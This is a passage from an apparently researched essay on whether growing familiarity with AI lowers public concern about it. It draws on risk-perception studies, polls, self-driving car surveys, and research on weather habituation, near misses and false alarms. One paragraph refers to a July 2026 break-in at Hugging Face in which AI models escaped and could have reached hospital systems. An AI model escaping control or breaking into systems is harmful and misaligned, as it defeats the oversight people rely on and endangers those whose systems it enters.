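In a 1987 review, *Perception of Risk*, Slovic concluded that dread matters most in how people judge a hazard. The more they dread it, the riskier they think it is, the more they want its risk reduced and the more they favor strict regulation. Unfamiliarity is much less closely related to these judgments. If that is right, getting used to AI would make people much less worried only if it also made them dread AI less.

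*Rating the Risks* gives one reason why dread can survive a long safe period. Someone who fears a rare disaster can live through many ordinary years without seeing anything that contradicts the fear. When people estimated the deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, almost 40% expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had put the immediate deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300.

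Experts' risk ratings, by contrast, closely followed the number of people each hazard killed per year and were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

### What changed in 35 years

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in August 2013. They used the same 30 hazards, all of which had become 35 years more familiar. These are the average ratings on the nine scales, each of which runs from 1 to 7:

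| Quality | A high score means | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | The risk is old | 4.41 | 5.33 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | They don't know the risk | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Scientific knowledge | Science doesn't know the risk | 2.98 | 2.40 |
| Control | People can control it | 3.73 | 4.32 |
| Voluntariness | People don't choose it | 3.24 | 2.85 |
| Catastrophic potential | It kills many people at once | 2.50 | 3.19 |
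| Dread | People dread it at a gut level | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| Severity | An accident is certain to be fatal | 4.37 | 4.16 |
| Delay | The harm comes later | 3.49 | 3.59 |

The first six changes were statistically significant and the last three were not. People in 2013 saw the hazards as older, better understood, easier to control and more voluntary. But the average rating for gut-level dread was nearly identical, and they thought the hazards were more likely to kill many people at once.

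Nuclear power shows the same split between familiarity and dread. In 1978 it was an outlier on both. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unfamiliarity but still had the highest dread rating, at 5.28.

The dread dimension also became more important for telling hazards apart. It accounted for 21% of the variation in the ratings in 1978 and 37% in 2013, while the share for unfamiliarity fell from 59% to 47%. Dread's share rose partly because the dimension now included how controllable and how voluntary a risk was, which in 1978 had belonged mostly to the unfamiliarity dimension, so the increase doesn't mean that people felt more dread.

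Fox-Glassman and Weber found that, among hazards with similar dread scores, people rated the more familiar ones as riskier. Handguns and smoking are old and well understood, and people know that they kill. Learning about a hazard removes uncertainty, but it may also teach people how dangerous the hazard is.

However, participants in 2013 accepted much more risk than those in 1978. The share of judgments that a hazard should be safer fell from half to 26%, while the share that its risk was acceptable rose from 40% to 66%. People also no longer wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought most dangerous. For instance, they rated handguns the riskiest hazard, but on average wanted that risk to stay about the same.

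If the same happened with AI, people could keep calling it dangerous while demanding less protection from it. Pollsters who asked only how risky AI is would not detect this.

Greater acceptance could reflect a shifting baseline or a correct response to safer technology. Smoking rates had nearly halved since the 1970s, and deaths from plane crashes had fallen even though many more people flew. The two groups of participants also differed. The League's members cared about the environment and may have had stricter standards from the start. Both samples were small, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that their study can't establish why views of any particular hazard changed.

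Some hazards moved the other way. School and college football and vaccination were long established by 2013, but both had risen in ratings of dread and unfamiliarity. Concussions had drawn public attention to how little was known about the long-term effects of football injuries, and critics of vaccines had become prominent even though scientists overwhelmingly agreed that vaccines were safe. So people can come to dread a familiar technology when they hear something new and alarming about it, whether or not it is true.

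### Where AI is on the map

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards in April 2025. About half of them worked in information technology. These are the average ratings for four of the hazards, again from 1 to 7:

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and logins | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
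| Malicious software | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar of the seven hazards, but workers rated only internet browsing as less risky. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also rated it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while unfamiliarity had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−0.05).

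This suggests that workers who get to know generative AI better won't necessarily think it less risky. But Carbone and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they compared workers who found AI more or less familiar and couldn't see whether anyone's views changed as AI became familiar. They also defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or video, such as ChatGPT. People might place an AI agent that breaks into computer networks much closer to nuclear power.

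A map that treats dread and unfamiliarity as separate dimensions of risk may be too simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI. One dimension, which closely resembled dread, explained most of the variation and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. Unfamiliarity did not form a clear second dimension, because how new or unknown a risk was overlapped at least partly with the first.

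People's sense of control and choice over a risk can be separate from their dread of it. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophe, fatal consequences and gut-level dread grouped together in all four cases, but in two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third dimension. A survey about AI should therefore ask about control and choice separately, because people might stop dreading a catastrophe and still resent having AI imposed on them, or the reverse.

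### The puzzle of the calmer users

People who use AI regularly expect less harm from it than other people do. But on most measures, the public has not grown calmer as more people have started using it.

In YouGov's June 2025 poll, the 47% of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society included only 27% of those who used AI tools at least weekly. These weekly users made up 32% of the public. If *x* is the share among everyone else, then

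0.32 × 27% + 0.68 × *x* = 47%,

so *x* is about 56%. Weekly users were only about half as likely as other people to expect a negative effect.

Now suppose that weekly use rises to 50%, that new users come to think like existing ones, and that nobody else changes their mind. The share of all Americans who expect a negative effect would be

0.50 × 27% + 0.50 × 56% ≈ 42%.

On these assumptions, every ten-point rise in weekly use lowers the national figure by about three points.

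AI use has grown. NORC (2026) asked Americans the same question three times in 2025 about using AI for personal activities. The share who did so daily or weekly rose from 26% in April to 37% in November, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Pew's figures for chatbot use exaggerate or understate the growth by an unknown amount, because Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) changed the question.

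At least at first, opinion moved in the opposite direction from what the simple calculation predicts. Negative expectations rose 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025. For changes in use alone to explain that rise, weekly use would have had to fall by about 44 points. If weekly users had stayed at 32% of the public and kept the same views, negative expectations among everyone else would have had to rise from about 37% to 56%.

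A later result from the same question wording fits the calculation better. In June 2025, 26% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society. The figure was 51% among weekly users, which implies about 14% among everyone else. By April 2026 the national figure was 31%. Growth in weekly use from 32% to about 46% would produce this increase even if the percentages within each group stayed the same. But a five-point change could also be chance, and negative answers may not have fallen, because the additional positive answers may have come from people who were previously in the middle.

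In March 2026, YouGov (2026) again found that 47% expected negative effects on society, but this time people could answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 27% did. Some of them might have chosen a negative answer from the earlier options, so the identical figures don't show that opinion had stayed the same.

Other surveys strongly indicate that wider use had not made Americans favorable to AI by 2026. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys that Roser compared. Opinion worsened most among young adults in Gallup (2026), even though they are more likely than older Americans to have used AI, according to YouGov (2026). If using AI has a calming effect, something else outweighed it in this age group.

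### Who chooses to use AI

Users may be calmer because using AI calmed them, or because calm people are more willing to use it. In the second case, which researchers call self-selection, wider use of AI would not improve opinion. If weekly use rose to 50% only because reluctant people started using AI for work but kept their old views, the national figure would stay at 47%.

Self-selection can also make both users and non-users look more negative over time, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 45% of new users expect AI to have a negative effect on society. They are more negative than existing users but less negative than the people who still don't use AI, so their move raises the figure from 27% to about 33% among users and from 56% to about 61% among non-users.

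YouGov found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, so about 40% had tried it without making it a habit. Some of them probably stopped because they disliked it, which would partly explain why the remaining regular users look calm.

Most research on familiarity cannot separate these explanations. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes German studies by Said and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI saw fewer risks and more benefits. It also describes surveys by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in which graduate students of computer science or analytics were more positive about AI than the public. But people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to study it.

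The same is true of people who make AI their career. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. When judging whether a development would be good or bad overall, the experts gave its risks about a third as much weight as its benefits, while the public gave the risks half as much weight as the benefits. Experts know more about AI, but they have also chosen to work on it and may gain from its success.

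People who know more about AI are not always less worried about it. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see greater risks, as did people with more education or more interest in politics. The kind of knowledge may matter more than the amount. A person who has learned to write good prompts and a person who has read about AI break-ins could both call themselves knowledgeable.

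Researchers could test whether using AI changes people's opinions of it by giving AI tools to a random half of a group of nonusers and comparing the halves several months later. Random assignment would make the halves similar at the start, so a later difference would show the effect of access. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity among the main influences on how people see AI's risks, but finds little systematic research on how those views form.

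### Why use might not calm worries about society

Neither self-selection nor a calming effect of use can explain a rise in negative opinion, so something else must have made people more pessimistic. People who use AI may learn little from it about the things that worry them.

In February 2026, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, according to Pew Research Center. Fewer, 31%, expected a negative effect on themselves, and 23% expected a positive one. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot can judge whether it helps them, but not how many jobs AI will eliminate.

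Daily use can also reveal AI's faults. YouGov found that the share of Americans with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50% between March and June 2025. The poll doesn't show how much of this distrust came from people's own experience and how much from news about chatbot errors.

Being exposed to other people's use of AI may be more worrying than using it oneself. In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 62% of Americans who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society. Self-selection could also explain this, since people who distrust AI may refuse to try it. But chatbot users choose when to start and stop, while someone whose employer, landlord or insurer uses AI did not choose that exposure and cannot control it. Lack of choice and control often goes with dread, so the spread of AI could make it both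 more familiar and more dreaded.

Familiarity with the arguments about AI risk may affect worry differently from familiarity with AI tools. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. Before the event, those who knew the subject well gave about the same probability of such a catastrophe as those who knew little about it, so hearing about the danger earlier had apparently not made them less worried.

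The event raised the average estimate by six percentage points. Of the 15 people with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate, compared with 39% of the 31 with moderate knowledge and 22% of the 32 with a great deal. Habituation would predict this decline with familiarity, but a simpler explanation is that people who had heard the arguments before had already taken them into account, so they had less reason to change their estimates. If so, people who react weakly to the latest warning can be just as worried as everyone else.

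These people had chosen to attend, and a sample of 89 is too small to rule out a modest link between prior knowledge and worry. They also gave their estimates straight after a persuasive talk, and its effect may fade within weeks.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because some people have ridden in them or share the streets with them, while others know them only from the news. The cars have also had serious accidents on known dates.

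AAA, the American motorists' association, has repeatedly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle:

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars fell by 15 points during 2017, before most Americans could have ridden in one. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to be killed by a self-driving car. A month later, fear was 10 points higher than in late 2017, and most of that increase remained a year after that.

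The next accident to draw comparable attention happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. In AAA's next survey, in early 2024, fear was no higher than a year earlier.

Something other than habituation may explain why the first accident raised fear and the later one did not. The pedestrian in San Francisco survived, a human driver had hit her first, and the state acted quickly. Fear had also risen by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so some people the accident might have alarmed were already afraid.

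Direct experience can't easily explain the 2023 jump, because robotaxis served only a few cities at the time. Most of AAA's respondents knew self-driving cars from news reports, or from driver-assistance systems that still need a human to watch the road. The national figure therefore mainly shows how people react to a technology they hear about, and they were still afraid after several years of hearing about it.

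In San Francisco, where residents see robotaxis every day, opinion improved much more clearly. Polls by GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for the cars among the city's voters rose from less than half in September 2023 to about two thirds in the summer of 2025, despite the serious Cruise accident soon after the first poll. These polls asked about support rather than fear, so they can't be compared directly with AAA's.

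Residents may have become used to the cars, but they also had good reasons to think better of them. Cruise stopped running robotaxis after the accident, while its competitor Waymo went on to complete millions of trips. Local opinion may have improved because Cruise, whose reputation was damaged, had gone and people had watched Waymo's cars drive safely.

Other research also links knowledge of self-driving cars with acceptance of them. Brauner and colleagues cite work by Robinson-Tay and Peng in which people who knew more about the cars trusted them more, and those who trusted them more saw less risk. Horowitz and colleagues, whose study Palm and colleagues summarize, found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons.

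A safe ride is also better evidence about the risks of self-driving cars than a good chatbot answer is about the risks of AI, because passengers who fear a crash learn a little about that danger from each safe trip.

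## What repetition does to alarm: weather, near misses and repeated warnings

The public has used AI chatbots for only about four years. People have lived with unusual weather, hurricanes and tornado sirens for much longer, and researchers have measured how their reactions change as these events recur.

### How unusual weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues used Twitter to find out how long Americans keep remarking on unusual temperatures (*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, 2019). They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a tweet as about the weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this worked.

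The study used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as the reference for each county and each week of the year. Since then, some places had warmed more than others, and at different times of year. Two counties could therefore have weeks equally far from their reference averages, even though one had had similar weeks for years and the other had not had one before. If people in the first county tweet less about the weather, repetition is a likely reason.

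Moore and colleagues made this comparison across the whole country using a distributed lag model, a regression that separates the effect of this year's unusual temperature from the effects of unusual temperatures in each of the previous 15 years. They also allowed for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties and seasons.

People tweeted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than the reference temperature, or a hot and humid week was hotter. But they tweeted less about a cold week if their county had experienced similar weeks two to eight years earlier. After more than five years of temperatures 3 °C below the reference, people in a county no longer tweeted more about such weeks. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though the estimates for heat are less precise.

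Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted to it, for example by buying warmer coats or air conditioners. They took the tweets that did not mention weather and used two programs to score how positive or negative each one was. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after 5 to 10 years of exposure, so the weather was still worsening people's mood.

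The number of tweets is a rough measure of salience, and it fell even though the harm did not. Similarly, people might stop posting about chatbots that invent facts while still losing time and patience to them. But neither measure shows how worried people were about climate change, just as annoyance with a chatbot is different from fear of what AI might become.

The change was also far too quick to be explained by one generation replacing another. That makes it more plausible that individuals' own baselines shifted. The bird study gave less support to this idea, because few people in it had forgotten a decline they had lived through. But people can stop remarking on something without forgetting that it was once different, and Moore and colleagues did not test anyone's memory.

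News coverage may have driven some of the decline, if editors lost interest first and the public followed. News organizations posted less than 5% of the tweets in a sample, so their own tweets can't explain the decline, but their stories may have prompted other people to comment. Moore and colleagues also expect people to get used to storms, floods and wildfires less readily than to changes in average temperature. Their result is therefore a better guide to how people react to AI's everyday errors and steady improvement than to a sudden break-in.

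### A moving baseline for AI

Moore and colleagues used these results to derive a formula for the weather people treat as normal. It is a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on years two to four. They applied it to 40 climate simulations that assumed high emissions for the rest of the century. The warming was very large relative to a fixed baseline, but temperatures were only slightly above the moving baseline given by the formula, and in 26% of years they were below it.

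The same formula can be written for AI, with L(t) standing for how capable AI is in year t:

perceived change = L(t) − [w₂L(t−2) + w₃L(t−3) + … + w₈L(t−8)]

The weights, w₂ to w₈, add up to 1. If they are equal and AI improves by 1 unit a year, the baseline is AI's level five years ago, since the average of 2 to 8 is 5. AI then always seems 5 units better than normal. If worry depended on perceived change, it would not rise as AI kept improving.

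Now suppose AI's capability doubles every year. The baseline is then only about 7% of the current level, so perceived change is about 93% of the current level and also doubles every year. But to someone who thinks in doublings, capability grows steadily, by one doubling a year, and AI always seems 5 doublings ahead of normal. Whether a shifting baseline can hide exponential progress therefore depends on the scale people use.

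The formula behaves differently at first, because the baseline still includes years before the improvement began. With equal weights and growth of 1 unit a year:

| Years since improvement began | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived change | 1 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 |

If most people first noticed AI improving after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, 2026 is the fourth year, and perceived change should have more than tripled since 2023. Weighting years two to four more heavily, at a quarter each, makes little difference, as the figure for the fourth year is still about 3.3. Yet Pew found the same level of concern in 2026 as in 2023.

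A baseline that moves as slowly as the one for weather therefore explains steady concern about AI poorly, and a faster one would fit better. If people compare AI only with last year's, they perceive 1 unit of change every year from the start. This is plausible because companies release new models every few months, whereas a given week of the year comes round only once a year.

This arithmetic only illustrates the logic. Nobody seems to have measured such a baseline for AI, and there seems to be no single unit in which the public perceives AI's capability. Researchers could adapt the weather study to robotaxis, which reached different cities in different years. They could count how often residents of each city post about the same kind of mishap, such as a stalled car blocking a junction, and see whether the number depends on how long the cars have been there.

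### Near misses

Unusual heat makes people feel worse each time. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, and people may take the good outcome as proof that they were safe.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version of the story the manager's mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one whose mission failed.

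In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive it when a severe sandstorm was likely. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen described the task in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a Harvard Business Review article. Participants knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Some were given an extra paragraph about near misses, which said that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of them chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who read nothing about earlier storms.

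Some of the first group may have reasoned well. If the 40% figure was right, the rover had a 22% chance of surviving three storms in a row (0.6³), so three escapes would be unsurprising and would give no reason to drive into a fourth. But a participant who doubted the figure might have thought the true risk was equally likely to be 40% or 5%. Three safe storms would then reduce the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 20%, and the expected risk from 22.5% to 12%.

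Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of learning did not fully explain the result. People who had read about near misses felt safer, but did not necessarily think the chance of failure was lower. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from associating storms with good outcomes, while the estimate of risk comes from applying a rule. This resembles habituation, except that it took one paragraph of reading instead of repeated exposure.

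It also gives some support to the idea behind the Lemoine effect, that people who have rightly dismissed harmless incidents will dismiss a dangerous one. But the rover experiment used the same kind of storm each time, so it doesn't show whether people would also have felt safe in a storm twice as strong, which is the case that matters if AI is becoming more capable.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Someone whose house survives a hurricane can conclude that the house held or that it almost failed. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves. They found this pattern in decisions about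 evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with varying degrees of expertise.

*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports that people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to prepare for a hurricane than people who read about either a near miss with visible bad consequences or no near miss. General willingness to take risks was the same in each group, but the harmless near miss had made the people who read about it more optimistic.

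Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that people differ in how dangerous they expect the event to be, not in how likely they think it is. Polls that ask only for a probability may therefore miss a fall in concern. Someone could give the same chance of an AI disaster every year while worrying about it less and less.

A news report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could emphasize that OpenAI found the problem and nobody died, or it could point out that the same models could have got into a hospital's computers. The hurricane research suggests that the first version would leave readers less careful than the second, even if both gave identical facts about how the models escaped.

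Reassuring people about a near miss may do more harm than frightening them does good. Dillon compared people who see a near miss as proof of vulnerability with people who see it as proof of resilience. Part of the difference comes from the second group being too relaxed. To show that near misses make the public more alert, researchers would also have to compare the first group with people who hadn't heard of any near miss.

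### False alarms

When a warning sounds and nothing happens, people may have been lucky, or there may have been no danger. Many people see warnings about AI as false alarms, since critics have announced dangers every year and most lives have gone on much as before. People may stop listening to such warnings, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

In Carnation, Washington, sirens meant to warn of a dam failure have gone off by mistake several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor drove to the evacuation site on a hill each time and waited for residents who never came. One resident said she would still feel a rush of panic at the siren, but would now wait to find out whether it was real. A survey that measured only her fear would not have shown that she had become less ready to act.

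Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the effect in US tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. They compared parts of the country by false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other measured factors equal. The national ratio fell during those years, which they estimate reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

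These effects are large and concern what people did in real danger rather than what they told a researcher. But the study compared places, and those with many false alarms could differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Simmons and Sutter could adjust only for the differences they had data on.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed people in the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether residents took shelter. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

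One possible reason for the conflict is that Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of how they respond to warnings, and people may say they respond more dutifully than they do. It is also hard to see how a false-alarm ratio could change the behavior of people who have no idea what it is. They might react to a few memorable false alarms without keeping count, but then the official ratio would be a poor measure of what influenced them.

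Only an experiment can control how many false alarms people hear. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to protect a town's roads from ice. Each round, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and a recommendation from a decision aid, then chose whether to pay for salt. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the recommendation was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part, and more false alarms made them less likely to follow the advice. The effect was moderate. LeClerc and Joslyn said they knew of no earlier controlled experiment on weather decisions that had found this effect.

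People who follow unreliable advice less closely may be learning that it is unreliable rather than habituating to it. If a system often recommends salting roads on warm nights, ignoring some of its advice can be sensible. Ignoring it becomes a problem when the danger grows but the advice still comes from the same source, as may happen with AI.

Part of the remedy may be to say how likely the danger is. According to the title of InsuranceNewsNet's report, warnings worked best when they included a probability. A forecast of a 30% chance of ice isn't wrong just because the roads stay clear. People who warn of an AI disaster in general terms can't defend themselves this way, and listeners may count every uneventful year against them.

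A false alarm doesn't always weaken the response to the next warning. In the summer of 1996, people in South Carolina left their homes before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached the same coast weeks later. Dillon reports that Dow and Cutter (1998) found the needless evacuation for Bertha had only a minor influence on people's decisions about Fran. People could see Fran coming on a weather map and judge it separately from Bertha. Most people have no comparable way to judge AI risks, so they may depend more on the record of those who warn them.

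Repeated alarms without damage can also reassure people who never doubted the warnings. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. Residents who had come through the earthquake without much damage tended to expect little damage from the aftershocks too. The warnings may have been good, but these residents gave more weight to their recent experience.

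### Repeated stories and changing categories

People often encounter the same AI incident many times, as news sites and friends pass it on. Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested the effect of such repetition in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (2023). They texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, as they went about their normal lives. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoing in these headlines as less unethical than wrongdoing they were reading about for the first time. In general, the more often they had seen a headline, the more lenient they were.

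This is some of the clearest evidence that repetition alone can weaken a reaction. Rereading the same headline gave participants no new information, so they couldn't have learned that the company had behaved better than they thought. Pillai and colleagues link the effect to weaker feelings, which fits habituation. Repetition also made invented headlines seem more true. Kasperson and colleagues made the same point about belief when they argued that repeated coverage amplifies a risk, but in this study people were less bothered by the story even though they believed it more.

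The experiment measured moral judgment, not fear, and repeated one story instead of presenting different ones. People may care less about the same break-in each time they read about it, but reading about ten separate break-ins teaches them that break-ins are common, which is a reason to worry more.

Frequency can also change what people count as a problem. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer, participants began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, participants began to count milder examples as threatening or unethical. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to resist it, did not prevent it with the dots.

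If serious AI failures became rare, people might therefore become upset about smaller ones, and polls could show steady concern about a shrinking danger. Conversely, when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants became stricter about what counted as blue. That is closer to the situation since 2022, because reports of AI failures have become more frequent and more serious. An invented quotation that counted as a scandal in 2023 may now hardly count as a failure. People who judge it this way have raised their threshold for what counts as serious, but they haven't become less worried about the failures that meet it.

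Judging colors in a laboratory is very different from judging news. Participants also saw the dots one after another in a single session, whereas major AI incidents are weeks or months apart. The change in categories could be much weaker at that pace. It could also be stronger, because people have more time to forget their earlier standard.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether dramatic warnings about AI distract people from its present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, described in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others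 about AI's benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In all groups, participants worried more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity. People do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide among its dangers.

Many participants had probably already seen such headlines, because warnings about human extinction had been in the news since 2023. If so, earlier exposure had not made them immune. But the experiments could not show whether the headlines would have affected people more if they had never seen one, or whether the tenth headline would have the same effect as the first.

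The 2026 Harvard event, where better-informed attendees were less likely to raise their estimates of the risk, comes closer to that question. Attendees heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study of the event, then a 35-minute conversation in which the moderator raised counterarguments, and then audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among those who knew a little about the subject, 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those with a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

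Prior learning could produce the smaller changes among better-informed people without any habituation. Suppose two people put the risk at 50%, but the first has heard one argument on each side and the second has heard ten on each side. If each argument counts equally, one more argument for danger moves the first person to 2/3, or 67%, but the second only to 11/21, or 52%.

Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience, possibly because they had arrived with less information.

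Prior learning doesn't fully explain this, though, because the groups arrived with similar estimates and the newcomers left with higher ones. If the better-informed people had already heard and accepted Soares' arguments, they should have arrived with higher estimates, and the newcomers should have caught up. The better-informed people may also have heard the objections, or people who come to a lecture on human extinction without knowing much about it may be unusually anxious to begin with.

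The talk's effect on newcomers may also have been temporary. The better-informed people may once have had the same jump in worry and then become less worried, which would look more like habituation. A follow-up survey some months later could have tested this. The organizers also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand. People surprised by the talk might have given a lower answer than they would have an hour earlier.

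Prior learning is still the better explanation, partly because the survey was not designed to detect habituation. Respondents estimated a probability, said how confident they were and judged whether the risk should be a global priority, but they were not asked how the prospect made them feel. Going by the rover experiment, feelings can fade while estimates stay the same.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

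An experiment on repeated exposure to AI incidents would need to control how many incidents people hear about, how those incidents end and how long ago they happened. Researchers could borrow the method of Pillai and colleagues and text real news items to participants over three months. One group would receive a dozen reports of different AI incidents that did no lasting harm. Another would receive one such report many times. A third would receive the same number of messages about something unrelated, to separate the effect of AI news from that of getting tired of the study.

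At the end, everyone would read about the same new incident, but half of each group would read that a weak system caused it and the other half that a very capable one did. Researchers would then ask participants how worried they were and, separately, how likely they thought serious harm was. Participants would also make a real decision, such as whether to let an AI agent open their email in exchange for a small payment. The decision matters because people like the resident of Carnation might still report alarm but no longer act on it.

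If repeated exposure only dulled feelings, participants who had read the dozen reports would be less worried than the control group but would rate the danger the same. If they had learned from the reports, they should also rate the danger lower, but mainly for the weak system. If they were equally calm about both systems, that would support Alexander's argument. If the reports had sensitized them, they would be more worried than the control group and more reluctant to let the agent in.

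The researchers should test some participants immediately and others after a month without messages, because the break should undo habituation but not learning. They could also describe some of the earlier incidents as cases where safeguards worked and others as disasters that almost happened, to see whether the hurricane results apply to AI.

Such a study would have to be large. Researchers need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in a figure near 50%. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the effect of repetition for weak systems and its effect for capable ones, they need about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or more than 12,000 in total. This is expensive but feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited over 10,000.

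Even then, the control group would keep seeing AI in the news, and all the participants would already have had several years of exposure, so the experiment could measure only the effect of a dozen more incidents. If most of the habituation to AI happened in 2023, a study that began now would find little, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it never happened. They could partly allow for this by recruiting people who have rarely used AI or followed news about it, though such people may differ from the rest of the public in other ways.

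## Whether people redefine intelligence, and whether that lowers concern

People could also stay calm about AI by changing their idea of intelligence. If an ability stops seeming intelligent as soon as a machine has it, no achievement will ever make a machine seem intelligent. This is the AI effect, which Alexander extended from intelligence to danger. The people who first described it worked on AI or wrote about it, and they were complaining that AI got too little credit, not that the public was too calm.

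### How chess stopped counting

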